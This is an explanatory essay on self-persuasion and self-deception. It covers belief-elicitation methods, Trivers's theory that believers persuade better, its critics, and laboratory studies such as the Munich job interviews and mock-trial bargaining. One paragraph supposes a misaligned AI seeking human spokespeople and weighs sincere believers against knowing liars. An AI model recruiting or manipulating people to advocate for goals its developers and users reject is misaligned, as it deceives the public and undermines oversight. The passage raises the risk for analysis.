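# Self-persuasion and whether sincere advocates are more convincing

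## What is claimed and how private belief is measured

Self-persuasion is a shift in a person's beliefs toward a position because they argue for it or expect to. Psychologists have produced the effect in laboratories since the 1950s, and economists have more recently asked what purpose it might serve. One answer, from the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers, is that people who believe their own case are better at persuading others.

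*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2017) describes an experiment in Munich that staged job interviews, with volunteers as both applicants and interviewers. Applicants took an intelligence test in groups of four and did not yet know their results. An interviewer would then meet all four, and an applicant would earn €15 if the interviewer ranked them among the best two. Shortly before the interview, a researcher asked each applicant, in confidence, how likely it was that they had scored in the top two. The test was already over, and the coming interview was no evidence about how it went. So if applicants who knew about the interview gave higher estimates than people who took the same test and expected no interview, the wish to convince someone had changed what they believed.

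### Three claims in one

The idea that believers make better advocates contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that a persuasion motive, meaning a reward (money, status or winning) for convincing someone else, raises private confidence. Private confidence is how likely a person thinks a claim is to be true when reporting confidentially, usually with money at stake for accuracy. The second is that higher private confidence makes a person more convincing. The third, and most demanding, is that a sincere believer is more convincing than a skilled liar using the same words.

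Any of these could be true without the others. Applicants might talk themselves into confidence because it makes boasting feel less like lying, yet do no better in the interview. Or confident applicants might do well merely because they name higher numbers. Suppose an applicant who privately thinks the chance is 80% tells the interviewer 85%, while one who thinks it is 50% says 65%. If interviewers simply reward the higher number, a liar can get the same advantage by saying 85%. Sincerity itself helps only if interviewers respond to things a liar cannot copy, such as an easy manner or a steady face.

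Researchers have studied the three very unevenly. Most have tested whether a persuasion motive changes what the advocate believes. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) compare their own results with those of eight earlier laboratory studies. For all eight, the outcome they list is a belief, judgement or choice of the person doing the persuading. They were collecting results of that kind, so their table does not represent the whole field, but only two of the eight teams are known to have also tested whether the extra confidence persuaded an audience. These are the Munich team and Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020). Soldà and colleagues' participants overestimated their own performance when they expected to persuade others, sought feedback in ways that favoured good news, and became more persuasive as their confidence rose.

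Almost nobody has compared believers with capable liars who use the same script. An experimenter would have to assign belief in the claim at random, give everyone the same words and the same reward for convincing others, and let the liars rehearse. The Munich study came close because every applicant spoke the same fixed sentence, but each chose the percentage that went into it. The researchers could only adjust for that choice statistically afterwards.

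### Believers and liars

Suppose the applicant came third of the four but tells the interviewer there is a 90% chance they made the top two. Three quite different kinds of applicant could say this.

Self-deception is holding a convenient false or inflated belief through biased search, reasoning or memory, when fairer handling of the evidence would have corrected it. A self-deceived spokesperson argues from such a belief. An example is an applicant who remembers the puzzles they solved quickly, does not dwell on the ones they skipped, and is sure by the time of the interview that they did well. A misinformed spokesperson argues from false information they had no particular reason to doubt, like an applicant who received another candidate's score sheet by mistake. Both are sincere advocates, since they believe the case they make. A knowing liar argues for a claim they privately believe to be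 false, like an applicant who thinks they probably came third but says 90% anyway.

Self-persuasion and self-deception overlap but are not the same. A person who spends 15 minutes preparing one side of a debate learns real arguments for it, so some shift toward that side may be reasonable. The shift becomes self-deception when they forget that they never looked for arguments on the other side.

Sincerity and lying are also harder to separate in data than in these three portraits. An applicant who privately puts the chance that a claim is true at 70% but tells the interviewer 90% believes the claim and overstates it. Schwardmann and van der Weele found that most of their applicants stated more confidence than they had privately reported, so the typical applicant fell somewhere on a scale between strict sincerity and outright lying.

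The distinction matters because a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject, might seek people to speak up for it. The question is whether it would gain more from spokespeople who believe what they say or from spokespeople who know they are lying. The experiments on self-persuasion were not designed to answer this, and there is the least evidence on the comparison that matters most, between belief and a skilled lie.

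### Why researchers pay for private answers

Asking people how confident they are does not establish what they believe. An applicant who has just learned that confidence may be worth €15 has good reason to practise acting confident in front of the researcher. In *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser*, van der Weele and Schwardmann raise this problem with earlier work, which found that people who expressed more confidence impressed others more. Those people may have been knowingly deceiving others rather than deceiving themselves. Studies therefore need to distinguish stated confidence, which is how sure people say they are to the audience they want to persuade, from private confidence. A study that records only stated confidence cannot show whether anyone's beliefs changed.

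Economists measure private belief by having people bet. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a survey of these methods, traces the idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926. The odds at which someone will accept a bet on an event reveal how likely they think it is. The difficulty is designing the bet so that people do best by telling the truth.

The Munich team used a procedure named after Gary Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak, who published the original version in 1964 to find the lowest or highest price a person would accept. The version for beliefs is a list of choices. In each row, the applicant chooses between a bet on themselves, which pays a prize if they were in the top two, and a lottery that pays the same prize with a known chance. That chance rises by one percentage point per row, from 1% to 100%. An applicant who is 70% sure of having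 made the top two should choose the bet while the lottery offers less than 70% and switch to the lottery once it offers more, so the switching point measures their private confidence. A computer then picks one row at random, and the applicant gets whatever they chose there.

Suppose the same applicant pretends to be 90% sure. In the rows between 70 and 90, they then choose a bet they think has a 70% chance over a lottery with a better one. If the computer picks the row with the 85% lottery, they have lowered their chance of winning by 15 percentage points, by their own estimate. Understating also lowers their chance, because an applicant who switches at 50 gets a 55% or 60% lottery in rows where they could have kept a 70% bet. Healy notes in *ExpEcon Methods* that the list has a practical advantage, since people need only pick the option they prefer in each row, and telling the truth works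 out best without any calculation of combined probabilities. The applicant's attitude to risk doesn't matter either, because every row offers the same prize.

### The quadratic scoring rule

The later study of debating tournaments by Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele used a formula in place of a list. The debater reports a number *r* between 0 and 100 for how likely a claim is. Once the truth is known, *R* equals 100 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and the debater wins a fixed prize with probability

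1 − ((*R* − *r*)/100)²

The penalty is the square of the distance between the report and the truth. Take someone who is 70% sure. If they report 70, they win with probability 0.91 when the claim is true and 0.51 when it is false. They expect the first outcome seven times in ten, so their overall chance is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. Other reports do worse:

| Report | Chance of prize if true | Chance of prize if false | Overall chance for someone 70% sure |
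|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 70 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 80 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 90 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Reporting truthfully gives the best chance of winning, whatever the person believes. Write *p* for the person's true belief and *q* for their report, both as fractions. The chance of winning is *p*(1 − (1 − *q*)²) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*²), which simplifies to 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)². Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when the report equals the belief. Misreporting by 20 percentage points in either direction always lowers the chance of winning by 4 percentage points.

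An older form of the rule paid an amount that depended on the score. Holt (2026), in *Belief elicitation and learning*, points out that a cautious person could then avoid all risk by reporting equal probabilities. Offering a chance at a fixed sum instead leaves only two outcomes, winning and not winning, so in theory even a cautious person wants the best chance of winning.

Exaggerating costs money, but not much. At the first two tournaments the prize was €30, so a debater who overstated by 20 points gave up €1.20 on average, and one who overstated by 10 points gave up 30 cents. In Munich the prize for an accurate report was €3, and the choice list penalizes errors half as much as the quadratic rule does, so the expected cost of a 20-point exaggeration was about six cents. Losing six cents would not stop some people from exaggerating to look clever, so the design must rely heavily on secrecy.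 The Munich instructions stressed that no other participant would see the number, so inflating it could not help anyone win the €15 in the interview. Schwardmann and van der Weele also checked in a follow-up experiment whether applicants were trying to appear consistent to the experimenter, and found no sign of it.

### How far to trust the numbers

These methods work less well in practice than in theory. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the quadratic lottery rule on beliefs they already knew. They told undergraduates in Pittsburgh the exact chance that a computer would pick a red urn over a blue one, and asked them to report it back. When the screen showed the winning probabilities for each possible report, 41.5% of the reports were wrong. When the researchers said only that honesty maximised the chance of the prize,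 21.7% were wrong.

The errors in the fully informed group leaned toward 50, and the table above helps to explain why. Someone who is 80% sure and reports 70 lowers their chance from 0.96 to 0.91 if they are right, and raises it from 0.36 to 0.51 if they are wrong. This reduces their overall chance by only one percentage point, and it looks attractive to a person who likes to hedge. Some students later explained that they stayed near 50 because it guaranteed them a 75% chance whichever urn came up.

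More recent comparisons have also been unfavorable. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that the quadratic lottery rule produced larger errors than asking people without paying them. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method was also less accurate than unpaid questions, but by a smaller margin, and people who were good with probabilities did better under it. In a review of the wider evidence, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

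This is a problem for research on self-persuasion, but a less serious one than it sounds. Participants in the urn tests had no wish to believe that an urn was red, so those tests measure confusion and hedging. Researchers pay applicants and debaters for a different reason, to restrain boasting and partisanship, and payment does seem to help with that. Schwardmann and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bullock and others in which rewards for accuracy reduced polarisation in survey answers. A pull toward 50 would also affect applicants and the comparison group alike. If both groups on average think they probably made the top two, the pull should shrink the gap between them and is unlikely to create one. The difference between two randomly formed groups is therefore safer to rely on than the level of confidence in either.

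### Instruments and standardised effects

Measuring private confidence well still leaves the problem of showing that it persuades. Good-looking applicants may be more confident and may also get better ratings for their looks, in which case confidence and success would go together even if confidence did nothing. Researchers get around this with an instrument, a source of random variation in one factor, used to estimate that factor's causal effect on an outcome it can influence in no other way. In Munich it was a coloured ball that gave each applicant a hint about their result and was right three times in four. Among applicants who had done equally well, luck decided who got the encouraging colour, and nobody could mention the ball in the interview, so it could sway the interviewer only through the applicant's confidence. (An applicant whom the ball misled was misinformed, in the terms used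 above, and not self-deceived.)

Researchers have measured belief in dollars, percentages and counts of correct answers, so results need to be converted to standardised effects before they can be compared across studies. A standardised effect is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how widely individual answers spread. In the list that Schwardmann and colleagues compiled, the two sides of a mock trial differed by $17,710 over what settlement would be fair, a standardised effect of 1.09. In the experiment by Soldà and colleagues, people estimated how many correct answers they had given, on a scale up to 31. Estimates were 0.65 higher among people who had already completed the persuasion task than among people who did not know about it, a standardised effect of 0.11.

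## Why believing one's own case might help

It is odd that the prospect of persuading somebody should push people toward an inflated view of their own test result, since such a view leads to worse decisions than an accurate one. Robert Trivers suggested a reason in his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's book *The Selfish Gene*. He argued that if animals often deceive one another, natural selection will favour those that are good at spotting deceit, which will in turn favour deceivers who hide the truth even from themselves, "rendering some facts and motives unconscious so as not to betray" what they are doing. Trivers made the argument in a single sentence, and the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception* (2011) that no sentence in social science may hold more insight per word.

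Trivers, in *Deceit and Self-Deception*, dates the idea to 1972, when he was thinking about conflicts of interest between parents and their offspring. He was puzzled that people have excellent senses but minds that distort what they take in. Psychologists often explained that the distortion makes people feel good. Trivers found this inadequate, because there should be less harmful ways to regulate happiness than holding false beliefs. He concluded that the main benefit must come from fooling other people. He also noticed that a false belief can benefit someone other than the person who holds it. A parent might induce a belief in a child that helps the parent but harms the child, which Trivers calls imposed self-deception.

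Trivers later worked out the theory in full with the psychologist William von Hippel in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011). The paper appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints long articles with short commentaries by other researchers and the authors' reply.

### What a believer might gain

The central proposal is that people who believe their own claims show fewer signs of lying. A liar may be nervous about being caught, may stiffen their face or voice to hide it, and may hesitate while inventing details. An applicant who sincerely thinks they scored in the top two has no lie to hide. Belief can remove only the signs that come from knowing the truth, so it doesn't help against an interviewer who can look up the scores.

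Believing also saves mental effort. A liar has to remember the true version, keep it out of the conversation and check each new statement against the earlier ones. A believer can spend that effort on the argument. This benefit partly overlaps with the first, because visible strain can give a liar away.

If the audience discovers the truth anyway, it may punish a believer less than a liar, because people tend to treat deliberate deceit more harshly than an honest mistake. Trivers notes that a self-deceived person can plead that they were not conscious of what they were doing. A knowing liar can plead the same, so the benefit depends on whether the audience can tell who is sincere. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier warned in *Self-deception* (2011) that self-deception can make a lie more damaging to a relationship. That could happen if, say, a believer keeps defending a claim long after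 a liar would have sensed trouble and dropped it.

The last proposed benefit is a more confident manner. Von Hippel and Trivers argue that people who overrate themselves also appear more confident, and that this brings many social advantages. This benefit is separate from hiding a lie, since an interviewer who never wonders whether anyone is lying may still prefer the applicant who seems surer. But belief helps here only if a confident manner is hard to fake.

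Many psychologists go further and suggest that overconfidence helps people by motivating them, even without an audience. Pinker objects that people could be motivated just as well without misjudging their odds. Suppose a venture has a 35% chance of success and is worth trying at those odds, but a person attempts only ventures that they think have a better than 50% chance. Believing that the chance is 70% would get them to try, but so would lowering their threshold to 30%, and then they would still know the real odds when they need them for something else. Pinker therefore accepts the theory only where there is an audience to deceive.

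In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole had already described a case to which this objection does not apply. They modelled people who give too much weight to immediate effort and so abandon worthwhile projects. Such people cannot simply lower their threshold for going ahead, because they will have the same weakness tomorrow, but a flattering belief about their own ability can keep them going. The model also limits self-deception, because people who know that they tend to forget bad news will discount the good news they remember.

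Guilt could be another motive. In *Protesting too much*, a commentary on the 2011 article, McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec ask why everyone is not a psychopath if smooth deception is so valuable. They suggest that people deceive themselves to keep seeing themselves as moral, and that fooling others may be a side benefit. In their account, one part of the mind produces flattering statements and another judges whether to believe them, much as a buyer judges a sales pitch. The judging part may stay unconvinced, but the person may keep repeating the statement because leaving it out would feel like an admission. Such an advocate could be insistent in public with little private confidence, and the audience might notice.

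### How one mind can be both deceiver and deceived

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* explains that philosophers traditionally modelled self-deception on one person deceiving another. The deceiver knows that a claim is false and intentionally gets the victim to believe it. If deceiver and victim are the same person, that person must both believe and disbelieve the claim, and must be fooled by a deception they are intentionally carrying out.

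Von Hippel and Trivers argue that different mental processes have access to different information. They rely on the divisions between conscious and unconscious memories, conscious and unconscious attitudes, and automatic and controlled processes. A memory can affect what someone does even if they cannot recall it, and an attitude can show in their quick reactions even if they would deny holding it.

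Trivers treats an experiment by Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim (1979) as the classic demonstration of self-deception. They played people recordings that included the listener's own voice, and measured the electrical conductance of the listener's skin, which rises with arousal. Some listeners said that a recording of their own voice was someone else's, even though their skin reacted as it normally did to their own voice. This is good evidence that conscious and unconscious recognition can differ. But the participants had no one to persuade, so the experiment cannot show that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others.

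Liars can also come to believe their lies more slowly, through errors of memory. Quin Chrobak and Maria Zaragoza (2008) showed people a film and then pressed them to make up answers about events that were not in it. Weeks later, some of them reported the made-up events as things they had seen. Someone who starts out knowingly lying may therefore end up believing the lie, without ever thinking it both true and false at the same time.

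The philosopher Alfred Mele thinks most of the puzzle about self-deception comes from comparing it with ordinary deception. In *Real self-deception* (1997), he argues that self-deception need not be intentional and that self-deceivers need not believe the truth as well as the falsehood. On this view, a biased search for evidence is enough, even if the person never knew the truth.

One objection to this broad view is that it makes "self-deception" just a grand name for biased judgement. Pinker gives the example of an inaccurate thermostat. People can allow for the error when they set it, and nobody would call the device self-deceived. He thinks the term fits only when a mind holds both an accurate and a distorted representation of the same fact, and the part with the accurate one controls what reaches the other part. In one well-known experiment cited as evidence of self-deception, people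 tended to recognise themselves in photographs that researchers had altered to make them more attractive. Pinker sees no sign that those people also had an accurate picture of their own looks stored somewhere. In *Two problems with "self-deception"*, the psychologist Robert Kurzban (2011) also objects to the word "self". He agrees that being wrong can be a social advantage, but sees the mind as a collection of specialised parts, with no single self to deceive.

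In their reply to the commentaries, *Reflections on self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers denied that two representations are necessary. People can deceive others by withholding a crucial fact, and they can deceive themselves by not looking for it. An applicant who stops reviewing the test as soon as they feel good about it never forms the accurate estimate that Pinker asks for. Persuasion experiments fit this broader sense of self-deception because they measure a change in one reported belief and don't test for a second, hidden one.

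The two versions differ in how much damage a false belief can do. In Pinker's version, part of the person still knows the truth, which keeps them from losing touch with reality. If the person never took in the truth, they lack this safeguard.

### When a false belief pays for itself

A small model shows how the gains and costs compare. Suppose a seller would gain *V* by convincing a buyer that a faulty used car is sound. If the seller lies knowingly, the buyer sees through the lie with probability *d* and the sale falls through, so the lie is worth (1 − *d*)*V* on average. If the seller sincerely believes that the car is sound, there are no signs of lying and the sale goes ahead. But the false belief costs the seller *c* elsewhere, for example when they overpay for another car of the same make. Believing is then worth *V* − *c*, which is more than (1 − *d*)*V* whenever

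*dV* > *c*

If a sale is worth €1,000 and the false belief costs the seller €100, a seller who holds that belief makes €900. A seller who knowingly lies makes €950 on average if the buyer has a 5% chance of seeing through the lie, so lying is the better strategy. If the chance is 40%, the liar makes only €600. The two strategies earn the same at 10%, which is the cost of the false belief (*c*) divided by the value of the sale (*V*).

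Punishment lowers that threshold. If a buyer who spots a deliberate lie also does €2,000 of damage to the seller's reputation, the lie is worth only €850 even at a 5% risk, which is less than believing is worth. The break-even risk falls to 100/3,000, or about 3.3%. A larger audience has a similar effect. If 20 people are listening, each has an independent 5% chance of noticing, and one warning is enough to spoil the sale, the lie fails 64% of the time.

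These figures overstate the benefit of believing one's own case, since honest people can look nervous too. If sincerity lowers the chance that the buyer walks away from 40% to only 35%, the seller gains €50 on average, which is less than the €100 cost.

An example from Pinker shows what makes *c* large or small. Someone who always dresses too warmly could adjust their thermometer to show 70°F when it is really 65°F. They would then dress correctly, but the thermometer would also show 35°F when it is really 30°F, and they would leave their potted plants outside to freeze. A false belief likewise does more harm when more decisions depend on it. Humphrey (2011), in *It takes a thief to catch a thief*, adds a disadvantage that he thinks von Hippel and Trivers overlooked: people blind to their own deceit are likely to understand less about how others deceive.

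Other people often suffer more than their share of the harm from a belief, as Trivers observes, and the believer's calculation does not include that harm. A leader who wrongly expects to win a war may talk a country into it and personally lose very little. The calculation also changes when one person induces the belief in another. In Trivers's example of parent and child, the parent gains *V* while the child loses *c*, so the parent may prefer that the child believe even when *c* is larger than *dV*.

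The model treats belief as all or nothing, while real beliefs come in degrees. *What to Maximize If You Must* (Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel, 2007) proves that in almost every strategic interaction, some distortion in what a player pursues benefits that player by changing how opponents behave. A tiny distortion barely worsens the player's own decisions, while its effect on opponents is proportional to its size. Suppose each percentage point of overconfidence gains someone €4 through other people's reactions, and *x* points of overconfidence cost €0.20 × *x*² through bad decisions. The person then does best with ten points, which bring in €40 and cost €20. At twenty points, the gain and the cost are both €80. If this reasoning is right, slightly inflated beliefs should be common and wildly inflated ones rare.

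### Whether there is much detection to evade

The theory works only if *d* is large enough to matter, and the psychologist Aldert Vrij, who studies lie detection, thought it was not. In *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive* (2011), he argued that von Hippel and Trivers had given no evidence that people are good at detecting lies and that existing research contradicts them. In most experiments, people do only slightly better than chance at judging whether strangers are lying.

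Von Hippel and Trivers had anticipated this, arguing that the usual experiment makes lying too easy because the liar has little to lose and the judge is a stranger who cannot ask questions. Vrij found their reasons for setting the evidence aside unconvincing. In their reply, von Hippel and Trivers kept to their position and concluded that none of the commentaries called for a major change to the theory.

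Poor lie detection does not refute the theory, since even a 5% risk of being caught can make belief worthwhile when the penalty for lying is heavy. But it does limit where the theory applies. In casual talk between strangers who will never meet again, a knowing lie should usually be the better strategy. In laboratory experiments, many people who lie knowingly, on the researchers' instructions, still go undetected. The audiences' failure to detect these lies can't be explained by the best deceivers believing what they say.

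Vrij also pointed out, correctly, that people who believe their own story are not lying, so the phrase "better liars" is misleading. The theory is about sincere false statements replacing lies, and these statements leave the audience just as wrong.

### The missing tests

In 2011 nobody had directly tested whether self-deceived people are more persuasive. Von Hippel and Trivers had evidence that people hold flattering beliefs and that liars give off signs, and they linked the two by argument. McKay and colleagues called the hypothesis "almost entirely speculative" and noted that von Hippel and Trivers acknowledged how little research there had been. The psychologist David Dunning, in *Get thee to a laboratory* (2011), found the idea plausible but wanted experiments in place of indirect argument.

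Dunning also proposed, as an alternative, that people deceive best by not caring what is true. In the model, a speaker who has never formed an opinion has no truth to suppress and no false belief to act on, so they might avoid both the risk of detection and the cost *c*. Such a speaker is neither a sincere advocate nor, strictly, a knowing liar, so an experiment that compares only believers with liars would miss them.

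In their reply, Von Hippel and Trivers could not answer the demand for data, but both later helped run experiments. Von Hippel co-wrote the study by Soldà and colleagues, in which people became more persuasive as their confidence rose. Outside the field, many readers already treat the theory as settled. For example, *7 Ideas That Should Make You Distrust Your Own Mind* (Trace, 2026) puts it first in a list of "load-bearing findings about human nature".

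### Self-persuasion as a by-product of arguing

In his commentary, Mercier suggested that the biases in the 2011 article come from a natural tendency to self-enhance, the confirmation bias in reasoning, and people's lack of access to their own unconscious minds, and that they do not aim at self-deception. The point about reasoning is based on a theory that he and Dan Sperber, also a cognitive scientist, set out in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). They argue that reasoning evolved so that people could produce arguments to convince others and judge other people's arguments. Someone trying to convince others does well to look mainly for support, since opponents will raise the objections.

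Self-persuasion then follows without any deception. A debater who has prepared only one side judges the motion by the arguments that come to mind, and most of those favour that side. Mercier thinks this bias can even make it harder to get a message across. For instance, a speaker who overlooks the opposing arguments may have no answer to an obvious question.

Von Hippel and Trivers have some evidence that biases of this kind are motivated. Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno (2008) gave people the chance to take an easy task and leave a tedious one to somebody else. People rated this choice as fairer when they made it themselves than when they saw another person make it. The difference disappeared when they had to remember a string of digits while answering. Excusing oneself therefore seems to take effort, and people seem to have had a less flattering judgement available all along. But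 Mercier and Sperber can accept this result too, because searching for justifications is a form of reasoning, which also takes effort.

Experiments that vary the audience and the arguments separately would do more to distinguish the two accounts:

| Situation | If self-persuasion evolved to fool audiences | If it is a by-product of searching for arguments |
|---|---|---|
| People list reasons for one side in private, with nobody to persuade | Little shift in belief | Full shift |
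| People expect to persuade someone but have no arguments to prepare | Clear shift | Little shift |
| The audience watches the speaker, compared with reading an anonymous text | Larger shift before a watching audience | Same shift in both |
| People must study both sides equally before they persuade | Some shift remains | Shift shrinks or disappears |

The Munich job interviews come close to the second situation, because every applicant said one fixed sentence and had no case to build. But applicants could still search their memory of the test for signs that they had done well, so the design does not fully rule out a by-product.

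Finding that believers persuade better would not show which account is right either. Mercier and Sperber's account does not require believers to be more convincing, but it allows for it, since a habit that evolved for one purpose can turn out to be useful for another. The accounts differ on how people become sincere advocates. If Trivers was right, offering people a reward for convincing an alert audience may be enough to change what they believe, whereas if Mercier and Sperber are right, the reward will have little effect on their beliefs until they start building the case.

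## Laboratory evidence that arguing a side changes the advocate's beliefs

Outside the laboratory, people usually choose which causes to defend, so a lawyer or salesperson who believes in a cause may have believed in it before taking it on. Researchers avoid this problem by randomly assigning participants to sides and then comparing their beliefs. They have done this with opinions on current affairs, lawsuits, and investments that pay the adviser a commission.

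### Role-playing and the boring task

In an early experiment, published in 1954, the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King asked students to give a short talk as if they sincerely held a view, while other students listened. The speakers worked from an outline that the researchers had written. On two of the three topics, the speakers moved further toward the assigned view than the listeners did, although both groups had encountered the same arguments. In a 1956 follow-up, King and Janis found that students who improvised a talk changed their views more than students who read a script aloud. Coming up with arguments therefore seems to matter more than saying the words, as one would expect from Mercier and Sperber's account.

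Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith reported the most famous result in 1959. They had students spend an hour on tedious tasks, such as turning pegs on a board, and paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. Afterwards, an interviewer asked the students how enjoyable they had found the tasks, on a scale from −5 to 5. According to the figures Schwardmann and colleagues give, students paid $1 rated the tasks 1.8 points higher than students who had told no lie, while those paid $20 rated them only 0.4 points higher.

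Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts conflict. The students thought the tasks were boring but knew they had just told somebody the opposite. Those paid $20 could tell themselves they had lied for the money. Those paid $1 had a much weaker excuse and could not take the statement back, so the easiest way to reduce the discomfort was to decide that the tasks had not been so dull. In 1967, Daryl Bem proposed a simpler explanation that involves no discomfort. He argued that people often work out their own attitudes from what they have done, much as an outsider would. An outsider would learn little about a task from seeing someone praise it for $20, but might well conclude that someone who praised it for $1 meant it.

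Festinger and Carlsmith paid students for making the statement, whether or not the next participant believed it. They did not vary the reward for convincing anyone, so their results don't show that a stronger motive to persuade produces less belief. The experiment is also weak support for Trivers, whose theory requires people to change their minds before they try to persuade others. The students knew they were lying and changed their minds afterward, too late to make the lie more convincing.

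### The mock trial

In a lawsuit experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer measured participants' beliefs before anyone began to argue (*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, 1995). The economist David Autor's lecture notes describe the procedure (Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Participants worked in pairs on a Texas case in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000, with one person playing the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew that the other had the same pages.

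The participants had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. If they failed, the driver had to pay the $30,560 that a judge had awarded after reading the same material. Each $10,000 was worth $1 in real money, so a $40,000 settlement gave the motorcyclist $4 and left the driver with $6. Each side also lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes that passed without agreement. Before negotiating, participants guessed the judge's award and said what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a $1 bonus.

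In an earlier version from 1993, Loewenstein and colleagues told everyone their roles at the start. People playing the motorcyclist predicted an award $14,527 higher than people playing the driver did, and pairs whose predictions were further apart found it harder to settle. But stubbornness could have caused both the extreme predictions and the refusal to compromise. The 1995 experiment therefore varied when participants learned their roles. One group learned them before reading the testimony, and the other only after reading it, guessing the award and judging what was fair.

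Learning the role before reading the testimony widened the average gap between motorcyclist and driver by $25,491 for the predicted award and $26,031 for the fair settlement (standardised effects of 0.93 and 1.09). Pairs in this group also more often failed to settle. By the time they negotiated, everyone had a role and the same money at stake, so the difference must have come from reading the testimony with a side in mind. According to Autor, the hypothesis was that people find it easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

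These results support only limited conclusions about belief, though. The second group gave its estimates before it had a side, so the comparison shows how a role affects people who hold it while they read, but not how far a role would move someone who already knows the evidence. The participants were also parties to the dispute and had money at stake. Someone playing the motorcyclist may have predicted a large award because they hoped for one rather than because they were about to argue for one.

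Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found smaller effects in the same direction. Schwardmann and colleagues put the standardised effects at 0.39 for the predicted award and 0.65 for the fair settlement, on average about half the size of the originals. The effect on how often pairs settled shrank so much that, in a Bayesian comparison, Hippel and Hoeppner found "no effect" more credible than the alternative. They still called the replication a success, which seems fair for beliefs but generous for settlements. They also found that the way people weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect that knowing their role early had on settlement.

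A test with law students came closer to real advocacy. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, gave an updated version of the case to 468 students at twelve American law schools and asked them to act as the lawyer for one side. The students had no damages to collect or pay, and those whose guesses came closest to the award could win gift cards worth up to $100. Among students who received no further instructions, those representing the motorcyclist predicted an award $8,172 higher than those representing the driver did, a standardised effect of 0.24 that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The two sides' estimates of a fair settlement were $16,351 apart, an effect of 0.49.

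In all four experiments with this lawsuit, people's roles affected their sense of fairness more than their prediction of the award. The prediction is closer to private confidence, because it concerns a fact and participants could earn money by getting it right. The smaller effect on predictions is therefore the better guide to whether advocates come to believe their claims.

### Advisers on commission

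Commissions give financial advisers a reason to favour one side. Britain banned these commissions in the hope of making advice impartial, but Chen and Gesche (2016), in *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice*, doubt that a ban is enough. In their experiment, described in *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, some advisers could earn a bonus by recommending a risky lottery to a client who knew less than they did. Only people who enjoy risk should have chosen that lottery. The researchers then withdrew the bonus and asked all the advisers to choose a lottery for themselves and to advise a second client. Advisers who had been offered the bonus chose the risky lottery, and recommended it to the second client, up to six times as often as advisers who had never been offered one.

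The advisers' choices for themselves are the more telling result. An adviser who praised the risky lottery insincerely to earn the bonus should switch to a safer one when their own money is at stake. Still, some advisers may have stuck to their first recommendation because switching would have felt like admitting that they had made it for the bonus. The bonus may also have changed how much risk they were willing to take without changing their beliefs about the facts.

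Like the 1995 lawsuit experiment, *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) varied the timing of information. Some advisers learned which investment would pay them a commission before they evaluated the options, and others learned it only after evaluating them in private. Those who learned early gave more biased advice, and their beliefs about the investments shifted too. In the comparison that Schwardmann and colleagues use, with 900 online workers, the timing made a 34-percentage-point difference in the share of advisers who thought the client would prefer the commissioned investment. Advisers who know about the commission from the start can give more weight to the evidence for that investment and may never conclude that it is worse, whereas those who have already judged it worse must recommend it against their own opinion to earn the commission.

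Advisers can persuade themselves only if there is something to be said for the investment. Gneezy and colleagues found that biased advice persisted when advisers had minimal justifications for it but disappeared when they had none. For instance, an adviser can talk themselves into a riskier fund that might earn more, but hardly into one that is worse in every respect. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, found something similar in mock wage talks between a union and management. Giving the negotiators background information about the dispute made their views of a fair wage more self-serving. More information also provides more material for a one-sided case, so it does not necessarily protect against self-persuasion.

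### How large the effects are

The table below gives the standardised effects that Schwardmann and colleagues compiled, including those for the replication. They could not calculate one for the boring-task experiment because Festinger and Carlsmith did not report how much the ratings varied.

| Study | What people argued for or expected to argue for | What the researchers measured | Standardised effect |
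|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and Loewenstein | Union or management in wage talks | Fair wage | 0.78 |
| Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) | One side of a lawsuit | Fair settlement | 1.09 |
| | | Predicted award | 0.83 |
| *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* | One side of a lawsuit | Fair settlement | 1.09 |
| | | Predicted award | 0.93 |
| Hippel and Hoeppner (replication) | One side of a lawsuit | Fair settlement | 0.65 |
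| | | Predicted award | 0.39 |
| Chen and Gesche | A risky lottery | Adviser's own choice | 1.15 |
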